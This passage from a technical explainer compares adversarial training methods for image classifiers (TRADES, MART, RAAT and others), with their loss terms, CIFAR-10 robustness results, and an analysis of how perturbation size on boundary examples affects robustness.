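When the network misclassifies an unmodified image, the TRADES penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed predictions cancels almost all of the clean loss's gradient at that image, because raising the correct class's probability there alone would widen the difference. The remaining gradient is at the perturbed image, where the penalty only pulls the prediction toward the incorrect clean one.

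MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, applies the label at the perturbed image. Its loss has two parts:

- a boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed image, −log p(correct class) − log(1 − p(most likely wrong class));
- the KL penalty multiplied by 1 − p(correct class), with this probability taken from the unmodified image.

The first part gives a wrong prediction a high loss even if the prediction is perfectly stable. The second weights the penalty most heavily on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. If an update moves the scores at both images by the same amount, the pushes in the table add up to 0.62 for TRADES and 1.70 for MART, so MART corrects this mistake more strongly.

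The second part is harder to justify. Yang, Kong and Kim derived a bound on robust error that suggests the opposite weighting, which penalizes images more if the network gets them right. They report that a method built on that bound outperformed MART by a wide margin. Their ARoW also uses a factor of the form 1 − p, but takes p from the perturbed image.

MART's results also depend on the attack. In the same paper, its accuracy was 57.84% under 20-step PGD, higher than TRADES at 56.79%, but only 51.84% under AutoAttack, where TRADES had 54.31%. Yang, Kong and Kim attribute this to gradient masking. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left 56.30% accuracy, while two of its other gradient-based attacks left 51.87% and 51.28%. The gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than all three, so gradients were still useful to an attacker, and the problem seems specific to attacks based on cross-entropy.

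### The Robust Alignment experiment

Few of these comparisons isolate the boundary examples, because most of the methods change the treatment of every image. Wang, Ye and colleagues therefore varied the attack on one group at a time. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD and ε = 8/255, and, as in MMA, used misclassified images only in unmodified form. They divided the correctly classified images into two groups. The boundary examples were those the model misclassified after a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size.

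They then trained more networks in which one group had a perturbation of 0.8/255 or none, while the other kept the full 8/255.

| Group with the weaker perturbation | Robust accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary examples | Hardly changed | Improved with a suitable perturbation size |
| Other correctly classified examples | Fell substantially | Not the main effect |

Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest that fully perturbed boundary examples contain too little pattern for the network to learn from, so fitting them complicates the boundary around the training images without protecting new ones. They call the underlying fault a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation. Ideally, in their view, half of a perturbation would change each layer's representation half as much as the whole perturbation does, provided the predicted label stays the same.

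Their training method, RAAT, uses perturbations of 0.8/255 for boundary examples and 8/255 for the rest. It also adds a consistency term, which works as follows:

1. Make two versions of an image by cropping and flipping it differently, and attack each one.
2. Blend the two attacked versions in a random proportion.
3. Penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

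The variant RAAT++ also uses MART's boosted cross-entropy and penalty. The table compares both variants with four earlier methods on CIFAR-10. One of the four, Cons-AT, penalises different predictions for two attacked versions of the same image.

| Training | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, natural | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
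| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

On ResNet-18, RAAT beat standard adversarial training by 0.8 points in natural accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat Cons-AT by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results varied across the three runs behind each figure. Wang, Ye and colleagues report that the weaker perturbations and the consistency term each helped on its own. But Cons-AT's results suggest that a consistency term can provide much of the gain without special treatment of boundary examples.

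They also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger recent training method, on a similar network. Natural accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. The method therefore improves only slightly on the best earlier methods, and the experiment on the two groups is more informative.

### What a tenth of the radius captures

A change of 0.8/255 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the experiment weakened the attack only on images that the network barely classified correctly. Most boundary examples in the usual sense, meaning those within the full ε of the boundary, could be among the images on which the attack was not weakened. On the digit-sorting machine, a tenth of the radius is 0.08 mm. The 7 mm sevens account for all the boundary error at the 6.5 mm threshold, but they lie 0.5 mm from that threshold, so they are not boundary examples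 by the experiment's definition.

RAAT sorts the images again at every update, using the current network, so an image in the closest group gets the full perturbation once the boundary has moved more than 0.8/255 away from it. The weaker attack is then a first stage for the hardest images, which may be why it reduces robustness so little.

The result is consistent with the theory behind robust surrogates. Robust error counts an image once, however small the perturbation that fools the network. Suppose a perturbation of 0.8/255 lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.45 and one of 8/255 lowers it to 0.05. The cross-entropy is 0.80 in the first case and 3.00 in the second, but the image adds one error in both. Both losses are above log 2, the minimum for a wrong prediction. The average loss divided by log 2 is therefore still an upper bound on the robust error when training uses the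 smaller perturbation, and the bound is tighter. The same reasoning supports friendly adversarial training, which also stops at a perturbation that has already caused a mistake. This reasoning does not cover the runs in which boundary examples had no perturbation, because the loss on those images could fall below log 2 while an attack still succeeded.

GAIRAT's weights break this bound. An image that withstands ten steps of PGD gets almost no weight, so if a stronger attack fools the network on it, that error adds almost nothing to the training loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues found the full perturbation essential for mostly these same images. Their experiment and the AutoAttack results for GAIRAT both suggest that training can weaken the attack on images the network already misclassifies after a tiny change, but cannot neglect the images that seem safe.

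The experiment conflicts with the assumption that every image needs the same perturbation, and it weakens the case for concentrating on the images closest to the boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues also conclude that reweighting boundary examples matters little for robustness, but they varied only the size of the perturbation, so the experiment does not test that claim. It also does not separate images that are misclassified under perturbations between 0.8/255 and 8/255 from those that stay correctly classified at the full radius. Weakening the attack on each group separately would show whether the loss of robustness came from the remaining boundary examples or from images that were already robust.
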